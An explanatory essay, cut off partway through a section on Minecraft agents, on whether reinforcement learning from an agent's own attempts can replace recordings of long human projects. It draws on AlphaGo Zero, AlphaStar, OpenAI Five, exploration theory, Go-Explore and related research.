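# Whether reinforcement learning makes recordings of long human projects unnecessary for training AI agents

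## The dispute over learning long projects without human records

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and reading the output. Developers are training agents to do work that takes people weeks, like building a large piece of software or taking a research question through to a paper. The internet has many finished products of such work but very few step-by-step records of people doing it.

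Researchers and commentators disagree about how much this gap matters. Some expect agents to learn long work from their own attempts, much as the game program AlphaZero learned without human games and the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason without human-written examples of reasoning. Others think attempts alone won't be enough and somebody will have to record people at work. They expect agents to succeed too rarely on projects that take weeks, and to learn too little from each success about which decisions led to it.

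### How a language model becomes an agent

A small job for a coding agent might be to repair a program that crashes whenever a user enters a date in February. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, defines a task of this kind by the program's files, a written description of the problem, and a set of tests that determines whether the repair worked. At the start, the agent does not know which of perhaps thousands of files matter. It searches, reads, makes an edit, runs the tests, and revises the edit if they fail. The whole sequence of situations and actions is called a trajectory, and it receives a single score at the end, 1 for success or 0 for failure. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives the probabilities of its next actions in each situation.

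Developers build the policy in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of mostly human text. Afterward, it knows a good deal about programming languages and bug reports but has had little practice using a search tool or responding to a failed test.

Imitation learning supplies some of that practice. Developers collect demonstrations, which are records of someone performing the task, and train the model to give each recorded action a higher probability. Good demonstrations are hard to get even for short jobs. *daVinci-Dev* notes that demonstrations from human experts are expensive and that existing agents, the obvious substitute, solve only some of the problems.

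The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own complete attempts, or rollouts. Suppose it tries the February bug eight times and the tests pass twice. In a simple version, every action in a rollout gets the same weight, which is the rollout's score minus the group's average score. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. Each action in a passing rollout then gets a weight of +0.75 and becomes more probable, while each action in a failing rollout gets −0.25 and becomes less probable. Imitation learning uses nearly the same calculation, except that the trajectory comes from someone else and every action has a weight of +1.

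Two difficulties arise even in this toy case. The first is exploration, the problem of finding actions that earn reward. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The second is credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions caused the result. A pointless edit in a passing rollout is reinforced exactly as much as the edit that fixed the bug. To address this second difficulty, developers can replace the outcome reward, a single score for the final result, with process rewards for intermediate steps, or they can train a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation.

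### What the finished product leaves out

For a job that takes six weeks rather than an afternoon, a demonstration is a recorded project, meaning a step-by-step record of how a person or team did the work, including the drafts, dead ends and decisions as well as the result. The record of a software project, for example, would include the design that the team dropped in the second week, the measurement that led them to drop it, and whatever they tried in between.

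Something close to this exists for academic writing. *ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to log computer science students' edits as they wrote five papers over four months. The log holds 61,504 edits, each with a time, the text before and after, and a label for its purpose, such as generating an idea or improving clarity. The students added about 119,000 words and deleted about 63,000. A model trained only on the five finished papers would get none of the deleted text. But the log covers only what happened in the text editor, so it leaves out the experiments, the conversations between authors, and what they thought about between edits.

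Writing software leaves a better record than writing prose, because programmers save successive versions of their work. But *daVinci-Dev* points out that these versions show which files a developer changed, but not how the developer found them, what they read first, or how test results shaped the next revision.

### Newman's argument about process and product

Steve Newman, a software engineer best known for Writely, the online editor that became Google Docs, built a general argument on this gap. In *Process vs. Product*, Newman (2023) observed that language models are trained on finished books and working code, but not on the writing and debugging that produced them. A model can learn the capital of France from finished text, but a procedure is harder to learn that way, which is why schools teach long multiplication as a method instead of handing out lists of answers. GPT-4, then the leading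 model, failed ten times out of ten to multiply 3523 by 5573, though Newman conceded that the example was a little unfair because of how such models break up numbers. A textbook author's next step is often to go back and change the outline, which ordinary training text rarely shows.

In forum comments posted as snewman the same year, he linked the problem to the length of the work. He wrote that language models had progressed because data was plentiful, but that there was no similar supply of data on chains of thought lasting a day, a week or more, or on complex debugging. His test case was a week-long software project, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would have a usable solution to these problems by 2027.

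Newman considered two ways to train AI on long projects and doubted both. The first was to train it on records of people working. Google had trained a coding tool on the sequence of edits that its programmers made, and the tool wrote a program the way a person might, starting with a working skeleton and then adding one function after another. But the edits did not include the programmers' thinking, their notes or the results of running their code, and Newman expected any model that imitates people to stay near human skill. The second was trial and error, as in the game of Go. Newman asked who would grade a million machine-written novels, and he noted that a whole task may yield only one signal of success. Two years later, his *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) described this as one bit of learning per month for month-long projects.

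Companies have since tried watching people on a larger scale and have run into problems. Meta announced in April 2026 that it would log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks, saying its models need "real examples of how people actually use" computers. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reported that more than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme, and that Meta let staff pause the logging or ask for an exemption. Then in June, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Meta would suspend the programme while it looked into security concerns.

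The 2023 essay predates reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of thought before they answer. Newman listed ways he might turn out to be wrong, and one was that models would learn to talk themselves through a complex thought process step by step. He was sceptical that they would, but they did, so his account of what models cannot do is out of date. His claim that records of long work are scarce does not depend on that account.

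He also didn't discuss another possible solution, inferring the process from the product. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats human text on the web as a compressed trace of the thinking behind it, and trains a model to fill in the missing reasoning. *daVinci-Dev* does something similar for code. It takes millions of changes that programmers submitted to public projects, lays out each one as if an agent were working through it, and has a language model write summaries in place of the programmer's reasoning.

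The method's obvious weakness here is that it permanently loses the programmer's dead ends. It identifies the relevant files from the ones the programmer ended up changing, so every reconstructed search goes straight to the right place. The recipe also drops any example longer than about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a limit that suits a bug fix but would exclude most of a six-week project. To restore real feedback, the paper adds rollouts, including failed ones, by an agent working in live software.

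### Actions, working time and the clock

"Weeks of work" can refer to three quantities that are easy to confuse in arguments about long projects. The horizon is the number of actions an agent must take to complete the task. Human working time is the number of hours a person would have to work on it. Elapsed time is the time between the task's start and its end. If an engineer starts a computation on Friday evening and reads the result on Monday morning, the horizon is two actions, the human working time is perhaps ten minutes, and the elapsed time is two and a half days.

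The best-known measure of agents' progress uses human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which the agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. This differs from the time the agent itself needs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task, whereas debugging a complex system counts as a long task because each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier fixes.

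Credit assignment gets harder as the number of actions grows. Elapsed time limits how many rollouts a developer can run one after another, and human working time largely determines the cost of recording a person. Newman's figure of one bit per month holds only if a month-long project also takes the agent a month. The figure is probably far too pessimistic for software, but it may be about right for a field trial of a new crop.

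In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about one working week, with the length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Newman doubted that agents would manage jobs of this size in 2027. However, the one-week figure doesn't show which demonstrations the developers used.

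There are reasons not to extrapolate the trend in task length to months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with data that OpenAI and Google released on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

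### The two arguments

The case for learning from rollouts runs as follows.

1. Systems have learned games from their own attempts, without human examples.
2. Language models have learned to reason from their own attempts, without human-written examples of reasoning.
3. Developers can score the results of long projects.
4. Some of a model's rollouts on long projects will succeed.
5. Training can tell the good steps in those rollouts from the bad ones.
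6. Either developers can afford enough long rollouts, or skill that a model learns on shorter tasks carries over to long ones.

Therefore agents can learn to carry out long projects without recorded projects.

Games and reasoning are precedents, while the other four premises are conditions that long projects have to meet. A critic can accept everything about AlphaZero and still deny any of these four. Scoring is an example. In discussing the limits of its own measure, METR (2026) notes that anything a computer can grade automatically can become a training environment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

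The final premise offers two alternatives, and the second, that skill from one-day tasks carries over to two-month projects, is the more ambitious. If it is true, developers hardly need long rollouts, and most of the worry about rare rewards and distant causes no longer applies. One reason for doubt, from Newman's 2025 essay, is that a longer project can require steps that would make no sense in a shorter one, such as spending the first two weeks building competing prototypes.

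The case for demonstrations can also be set out in steps.

1. Learning long projects from rollouts requires scores, some successes, a way to tell good steps from bad, and either affordable attempts or skill that carries over from shorter tasks.
2. For at least some work that lasts weeks, one or more of these is missing.
3. Recorded projects would make good what is missing.
4. Nothing cheaper would, whether ordinary text, reconstructed reasoning or demonstrations of shorter tasks.

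Therefore agents need some recorded projects to learn such work.

This side must show that at least one of the conditions fails and that recordings would fix that failure. Its task looks easier because one failure is enough, but advocates tend to skip the second step. If a model never succeeds on its own, a recording clearly helps because it contains a success. If the problem is telling good steps from bad, the benefit is less clear, because people waste effort too, and a log of ten thousand human actions does not mark the two hundred that mattered. If the problem is cost, recordings also cost money, since someone has to pay an expert for six weeks of work, and the expert has to agree to be recorded.

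### What "unnecessary" could mean

The claim that recordings of long projects are unnecessary can mean three things, and evidence for one may not support the others. It can mean that agents can learn to do long projects without recordings. A single agent that mastered month-long work without training on recordings of such work would establish this for its field. It can also mean that learning without recordings costs no more. One success is weak evidence for this, because the developer might have achieved the same result for a tenth of the money with fifty good recordings. Finally, it can mean that recordings would add nothing, even for an agent that already trains on its own rollouts.

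Meta has put up with a staff petition against its logging programme, so it presumably believes that the data will add something. It could still think that its agents would be able to learn without the data.

Every agent under discussion starts from a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including textbooks on project management and engineers' accounts of what went wrong, so none of these claims is about learning without human data. The question is what recordings of the work itself would add. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same budget and give recorded projects to only one of them, but it would first require a large stock of recorded projects.

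## Game programs that learned without human games

Researchers have run something close to this direct test on the board game Go. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts and had then improved through self-play, meaning games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes DeepMind's later program AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only from self-play. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games for comparison.

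### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move (the policy) and an estimate of who will win (the value function). Both are random at the start.

Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 40% and move B only 5%. Before it plays, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play to a position that the search has not yet evaluated, and the network estimates who is winning there. The program keeps an average of these estimates for each move along the way. Inside a simulation, it picks the move with the highest total of this average and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves with a higher probability under the policy and shrinks each time the search tries the move. Early simulations therefore mostly explore A, but if the positions after B keep getting better estimates, later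 simulations go to B. If 1,000 of the 1,600 end up going through B, the search gives B a probability of 62.5%.

The program picks its move using the search's probabilities, then searches again from the next position, and so on until the game ends and the rules determine a winner. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller for each position in the game:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

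z is +1 if the player to move won the game and −1 if that player lost, and v is the network's estimate of z. For each move a, π(a) is the probability from the search, and p(a) is the probability from the policy. The first part trains the value function to predict who won. The second trains the policy towards the search result, so B's 5% rises towards 62.5%. A small extra term keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The next search starts from a better policy and a better value function, and usually finds better moves.

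AlphaGo Zero's search gives the policy a separate target for every move, so a blunder doesn't become more probable just because the program won the game anyway. The simple training method in the February bug example has no such separate targets.

### Self-play against human games

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A network trained on human games played better at first and remained better at predicting human professionals' moves, but Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

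AlphaGo Zero also played AlphaGo Master, which had the same learning algorithm and network design but started from human games. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat Master 89–11. Master also used hand-designed features of the position, so the match doesn't show whether starting from human games did harm.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), report that it trained on chess for about nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips generating its training games. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against the shogi champion program Elmo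 and 61% against a version of AlphaGo Zero. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong, and notes that nobody had managed to write good rules of thumb for Go by hand.

The first premise of the case for rollouts is true for these games. The programs rediscovered much of what people knew, including common chess openings and standard corner sequences in Go, but not in the order people learn it. Human beginners learn early about ladders, a simple capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, while AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. A teacher can show a ladder in a minute, so a demonstration may still be a faster way to get knowledge that a program can find for itself.

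### StarCraft II and the return of human games

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, again started by learning from human games. Players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, and they see only part of the map. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) why they expected self-play to struggle. If an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units builds aircraft and uses them badly, it will lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. To discover that aircraft are worth having, it would need to stumble on a long and precise sequence of actions that both builds them and uses them well.

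DeepMind had 971,000 replays of games by players in the top 22%. A replay contains the player's actions as well as the result, so it is a full demonstration. AlphaStar first learned to imitate these actions. Reinforcement learning then penalized it when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitating model. In some games, it was also rewarded for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which the player built structures and units.

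An ablation is an experiment that removes parts of a system to see how much they matter. The one on human data gave these results, in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four:

| How the agent used human replays | Elo |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
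| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the imitating model | 1,400 |
| The same, with a reward for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was worse than the game's own "very easy" bot, which scores 418 on this scale, where a bot that never acts scores 0. Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points. Most of the later gain came from continuing to use the human games while the agent learned from its own. The human games evidently helped the agent explore, and they didn't limit it to the skill of the people it had imitated. In the full system, the agent trained only by imitation ranked above 84% of human players, and the final agents ranked above 99.8%.

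This is probably the best evidence from games in favor of demonstrations, but the ablation was small, using one map and one match-up and stopping after 10¹⁰ steps. The full system processed about 50,000 steps per second for each agent, so 10¹⁰ steps corresponds to a little over two days of training, compared with 44 days for the final agents. The experiment shows that human games saved a great deal of practice, but not that self-play would have failed with much more of it.

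The replays were also a free by-product of people playing online. No similar supply of recordings exists for long projects, and the ScholaWrite log covers five papers. Vinyals and colleagues don't report how AlphaStar would have done with fifty or five thousand replays. They did find that quality mattered. Further training on 16,000 winning games by very strong players raised the imitating agent's win rate against the game's "elite" bot from 87% to 96%.

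### Dota 2 and the price of doing without

OpenAI built a program, OpenAI Five, that learned to play Dota 2 by playing against its current and earlier versions, without imitating people (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). In Dota 2, two teams of five characters called heroes compete in a game that lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 steps for the program. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in a version of the game limited to 17 of the 117 heroes.

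OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 during ten months of training, according to OpenAI. At 45 minutes a game, this comes to roughly half a billion games, a hundred times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days. Some of the computing power was needed because the team was still developing the system during training. A second agent, trained with the finished code, used about a fifth of the computing power and beat the first in more than 98% of games.

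OpenAI Five also used human knowledge. The team used shaped rewards, meaning extra rewards for events that usually lead to a win. Winning was worth 5 points, but an agent also gained points for collecting gold or destroying enemy buildings and lost a point when its hero died. Team members chose these values based on their own experience with the game. They wrote scripts for some decisions, including which items to buy and in what order. The system's only data from human games was a record of the items people usually buy, and the team used it to vary purchases during training.

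A smaller experiment tested how much the shaped rewards mattered. With a reward only for winning or losing, the agent learned much more slowly but reached a skill rating of 155. On that scale, a random player scores 0, a simple bot written by the team scores about 100, and the version that beat the champions scores 254. This is encouraging for the rollout side because the agent learned from one result per 20,000 steps. Shaping seems mainly to have reduced the amount of practice needed, at least up to that level.

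People scripted OpenAI Five's purchases. Berner and colleagues point out that AlphaStar used statistics from human replays for similar decisions, such as which buildings to construct first. In both games, people supplied much of the plan for the whole game, which is the part most like managing a project. The OpenAI team thought OpenAI Five could have become even better without the scripts, but they left them in because it was already superhuman.

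### What made self-play work

Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Zero's approach is "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see everything. Berner and colleagues expected their method to work in any two-team, zero-sum environment if a developer can run hundreds of thousands of simulated copies at once.

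These programs could learn without human games largely because the rules were exact, games were easy to restart, the opponent was equally strong, the winner was undisputed and each game ended quickly. A month-long software project comes closer to meeting these conditions than most research does, but neither has an opponent, which may be the hardest thing to replace.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Every game had a winner, so it had something to learn from even when it played at random, and its opponent improved exactly as fast as it did. The difficulty of a project doesn't adjust to the agent in this way. If a model is too weak to finish a six-week project, all of its attempts fail and it learns nothing. Developers can start with easier tasks and work up, but someone has to find and order those tasks.

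Even an equally skilled opponent isn't always enough. The StarCraft agent trained without human data had one, but an agent learns little about aircraft by beating a player who can't use them. Strategies can also form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. To address this, DeepMind trained twelve agents together in a league, where some were assigned to find weaknesses in the others.

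AlphaGo Zero could look ahead because the exact rules of the game let it compute the position that follows from any move. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five managed without this kind of search, but they still needed a copy of the game to play in. An agent writing software can run its code and see exactly what happens, but it can't simulate a client who may change the specification in the third week. In research, the missing rule is often what the project is meant to find out, so a simulator for a trial of a new crop, for example, would already have to contain the answer.

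Most software is also easy to reset. A developer can copy all the files as they stood on day 17 and let the agent try ten ways of continuing, much as AlphaGo Zero's search returns repeatedly to the same position. This stops working once customers are using the product and storing data in it. A biologist who has used up a tissue sample can't go back either.

Even Go needed carefully chosen rules for deciding who won. Under the scoring rules that people use, the result is unclear if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so AlphaGo Zero trained with rules that always give a score. Tests can determine whether a software project succeeded if they cover what the client wanted, but no comparable test exists for whether a research paper was worth writing.

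AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on each move, so a 150-move game took about a minute. Dota games could take up to two hours to generate, which was already too long for OpenAI to wait before training on them. In an early version of the system, the machines sent back only complete games. By the time the data arrived, the policy had changed thousands of times, and updates based on the old games were often useless or harmful. The team switched to sending data every 256 steps, about half a minute of play, and used a value function to estimate how the rest of the game would go.

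Developers could divide a long software project in the same way. They would then need a value function that can estimate from a half-finished program how well it will turn out, which is much harder than counting heroes and towers. Dividing up a crop trial would not shorten the wait for each result.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, draw a much broader conclusion from such successes in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They predict that agents will acquire superhuman abilities "by learning predominantly from experience". They accept that imitation has given language models a wide range of human skills, but they don't expect it to take the models far beyond people. They expect future agents to learn from long streams of experience instead of short exchanges, with rewards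 based on what happens in the world instead of on people's judgement of the agents' plans.

*Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) describes how David Silver and Richard Sutton divide recent AI into three periods: learning in simulations, as AlphaGo did; learning from human data; and learning from experience, which begins with DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof. Silver has since acted on this view. In January 2026, Fortune reported that he was leaving DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company that would pursue AI smarter than any human.

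An agent that learns "predominantly" from its own experience could still need a few recorded projects to get started. The paper therefore supports the claim that experience will matter most, but not the stronger claim that recordings are unnecessary.

Researchers may have chosen these games because they meet the conditions for self-play, in which case success in them is weak evidence about work that doesn't meet those conditions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper on AlphaZero, noted that Go suited the neural networks because its moves are simple, its board is symmetrical and every game ends in a win or a loss. The paper described chess and shogi as less suitable, but the method mastered both. According to the AlphaGo Zero paper, algorithms much like those first developed for such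 games later worked well in robotics and industrial control.

AlphaZero's method clearly works on games other than Go, but chess is still a short game with exact rules and two players. StarCraft and Dota are less like Go, and the developers of programs that played them brought human knowledge back, through replays for StarCraft and through shaped rewards and scripts for Dota. A six-week project is even less like Go. AlphaZero's record is therefore weak evidence about such projects until someone shows what will replace the conditions they lack.

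Some of Sutton's later remarks support the objectors. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about a company the two men founded, he said that AlphaZero's success without human knowledge "could have gone either way". He sees no reason in principle why prior knowledge and learning should conflict, but he complains that, in practice, researchers attached to human knowledge tend to neglect learning.

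Sutton dismissed simulators: "The world is infinitely complex and any simulation of it is microscopic." Javed, a former student of his, asked whether the only problems worth solving are those for which a company can first hire a large team of engineers to build a simulation. AlphaZero learned entirely inside a simulator, but that simulator was perfect. If Sutton and Javed are right, developers can't expect to copy its success just by building simulated offices and laboratories for agents to practise in.

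Their alternative is for agents to keep learning while they do real work. Sutton said today's language models don't do this because their weights stay fixed once people are using them. Learning on the job would remove the need to simulate the client or the crop. But the agent would lose the easy resets and the millions of attempts that AlphaZero had, and any failures while it was learning would be on real projects that somebody was depending on.

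## Exploration and the first success

AlphaZero could learn from its earliest games because even random play produced winners. An agent working on a project might fail every time. If all eight rollouts in the February bug example fail, training leaves the policy unchanged, and the same would be true if there were eight thousand failures. A value function doesn't help, because it would learn to predict zero everywhere. So the fourth premise of the case for rollouts, that some attempts on long projects will succeed, has to be true before training can begin.

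### How many attempts the first success takes

Suppose a task requires n correct decisions, and the policy gets each one right with probability q, whatever happened before. An attempt then succeeds with probability p = qⁿ. Let E be the expected number of attempts up to and including the first success. The agent makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and needs another E attempts on average. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p = 1/qⁿ.

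| Decisions that must be right | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | about 8 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 10⁶⁰ | 1.4 billion | 7.5 |
| 2,000 | over 10⁶⁰⁰ | 10⁹¹ | 540 million |

Small changes in q have a large effect on the chance of success. With 200 decisions, a policy that is right 99% of the time succeeds about once in eight attempts, while one that is right 90% of the time practically never succeeds. Pretraining raises q a great deal before the agent's first attempt, which is why language agents can begin learning from reinforcement at all.

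The formula is too pessimistic about most real work because it treats every mistake as final. A programmer who makes a bad edit usually sees a test fail and fixes it. Suppose a policy is right 90% of the time, notices every mistake and gets a second try at each decision. It then gets 99% of decisions right (1 − 0.1 × 0.1), and the number of attempts needed falls from 1.4 billion to seven or eight. The dangerous mistakes are those that nobody notices until late, such as a database design from week one that can't hold the data the client sends in week six.

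Suppose an agent succeeds at half of all one-week tasks, which is about the level Faisal reported for recent models. If a six-week project were six independent weeks, one attempt in 64 would succeed, and a software developer could probably run that many attempts. A 26-week project would take about 67 million attempts on average. Real weeks aren't independent, so these numbers aren't forecasts, but they show how quickly a project can become infeasible as it gets longer.

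### The combination lock

Learning theorists study this problem with a toy task called the combination lock. In the version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the learner moves along a chain of states. In each state, one action leads to the next state and the other ends the attempt. A learner that doesn't adjust its exploration to what it has seen must guess the whole combination at once, so a 20-step lock takes it about a million attempts.

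*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the plain lock is easy once the learner can see that it has gone wrong. If it falls at step 3, it can remember this and choose the other action there next time, so it will open a 20-step lock after at most 20 failures. An outcome reward doesn't show where the learner fell, since a fall at step 3 and a fall at step 19 both score 0.

The lock is much harder to open if the learner can't see its mistakes. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) describes a version in which every step looks the same until the last one, when the learner finds out whether it succeeded. The paper proves that the number of attempts any learner needs then grows exponentially with the length of the lock. A single recording of someone opening this lock would contain the whole combination. The lock resembles a project whose early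 mistakes stay hidden, and it is the clearest theoretical case for demonstrations.

An expert who answers questions can help even more than a recording. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (2017) considers a tree in which the learner goes left or right at each fork and receives a penalty that depends on where it ends up. Regret is the total extra penalty the learner receives over N attempts compared with the expert. In a tree with S states, any reinforcement learning method has regret of at least order √(SN), while a learner that can consult the expert has regret of order ln S, which is about 14 for a million states. If the learner goes right at the first fork and the expert reveals that left would have led to a smaller penalty, the learner never has to explore the right half of the tree.

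The expert in this proof can judge both options at any fork the learner reaches, while a recording shows only what the expert did in the situations that came up. A recording would be enough in the tree, because the best path never changes, but no two projects are the same. The paper proves a smaller, polynomial saving for tasks in general.

A learner can also avoid the exponential amount of exploration without an expert, by starting with shorter tasks. *TorsionNet* (2020), a paper on finding the shapes of molecules, analyses a learner that practises on a lock of one step, then two, and so on. Even if it explores at random, the total practice it needs grows roughly with the cube of the final length. *h1* (2025) proves a similar reduction for a simplified model of long reasoning. But someone has to supply suitable shorter locks.

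### Starting near the end

One demonstration can supply a series of shorter tasks. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, first tried this on a toy task much like the combination lock, in which an agent walks along a cliff and one wrong step sends it over the edge. They started the agent one step from the goal, so it had only one choice to learn. Once it had learned that, they started it two steps away, where only the earlier choice was new, and so on back to the beginning.

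If the agent guesses between two actions and remembers what it has learned, each stage takes about two attempts, so twenty stages take about 40 instead of a million. In their experiment, the number of training steps needed grew with the square of the cliff's length, but exponentially when the agent always started from the beginning.

They then applied the method to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a series of rooms, collecting keys and avoiding traps. To get the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder and a rope, go down another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. An agent that acts at random earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

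Salimans and Chen were novices at the game, so they recorded their demonstration with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. The demonstration scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes. In training, the agent first played from a point near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of the rollouts matched or beat the demonstration's score on the rest of the game, the program moved the starting point a little earlier. The final agent played from the beginning and scored 74,500.

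The recording supplied only places to start and scores to match. The agent never imitated the recorded actions, so it could improve on them. It picked up extra diamonds and took advantage of the fact that a key reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen hadn't known.

Training from one demonstration still took 128 graphics processors two weeks and about 50 billion frames of play. The resulting agent was also brittle, and its average score fell to 10,000 when the researchers made the game repeat its previous action a quarter of the time. OpenAI's 2018 announcement, under the same title, adds that some runs never converged and that the researchers could not find settings that worked for the full training on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

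The method also needs the full state of the game at each starting point, which a video of the screen doesn't contain. For a software project, the equivalent is a series of snapshots of the files and data, and programmers' version histories already contain much of this. They lack the reasoning and searches between versions, but a backward curriculum doesn't need those because the agent works out how to proceed from each snapshot. For exploration alone, AI developers may not need full recordings of projects. However, the snapshots leave out what the programmers knew but never wrote down, so an agent that starts in week five won't know why the team rejected the obvious design in week two.

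Restarting partway through a task doesn't always help, even in theory. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) constructs a lock from repeated blocks that all share one hidden combination. A learner that can restart from states along the way still needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of a block.

### Go-Explore

About six months after OpenAI's announcement, *Go-Explore* (2019) presented an algorithm that scored over 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge without a human demonstration. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) traces the failures of earlier algorithms to two problems. An agent may leave a promising area and forget how to get back, or it may know the way but never arrive because it keeps trying random actions on the route.

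Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, restores the game to that point, and then tries random actions. If it reaches a new situation, it adds it to the archive along with the actions that led there. The algorithm shrinks each game image to a coarse version and treats images whose coarse versions match as the same situation, so the archive doesn't fill up with nearly identical frames.

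The result is a long list of actions that works only if the game behaves identically every time. To train a policy that can cope with variation, Ecoffet and colleagues used a modified version of Salimans and Chen's backward method, replacing the human recording with trajectories from ten runs of Go-Explore. In the harder condition, where actions are randomly repeated, the trained agent averaged 43,791 points, compared with 10,000 for the earlier agent trained from a human demonstration. An average human player scores 4,753. An agent trained the same way also beat the average human player at Pitfall.

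When Go-Explore was given some human knowledge about what distinguishes one place from another, such as the room number and the keys the player holds, its average score on Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. Go-Explore also worked on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on the correct shelf. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm earned no reward in a billion frames of this task. Go-Explore found successful attempts, and the policies trained from them succeeded in 99% of trials.

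So the human demonstration was unnecessary for Montezuma's Revenge, provided that the program could save and restore the game. A software project can also be saved and restored fairly well. It is much harder to decide when two half-finished programs count as the same state, or which of a thousand of them is worth returning to. Shrinking the screen image, which was enough to group states in the game, doesn't work for programs, and random edits to a program are far less likely to lead anywhere than random moves in a game. A language model could suggest the edits and judge which versions look promising, but then the search would depend on how good the model's judgement already is.

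### Two routes to a Minecraft diamond

To get a diamond in the video game Minecraft, a player has to chop wood, craft a series of tools, smelt iron and dig deep underground. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Two research teams trained agents to do this, one using a lot of video of people playing and the other using none.

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) started with about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet. These show the screen but not which keys the player pressed, so the team paid people to play while they recorded their actions. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a model that infers actions from video. They then applied the model to the internet videos and trained a policy to imitate the inferred actions. After that, they trained the policy further by reinforcement learning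 in the game, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

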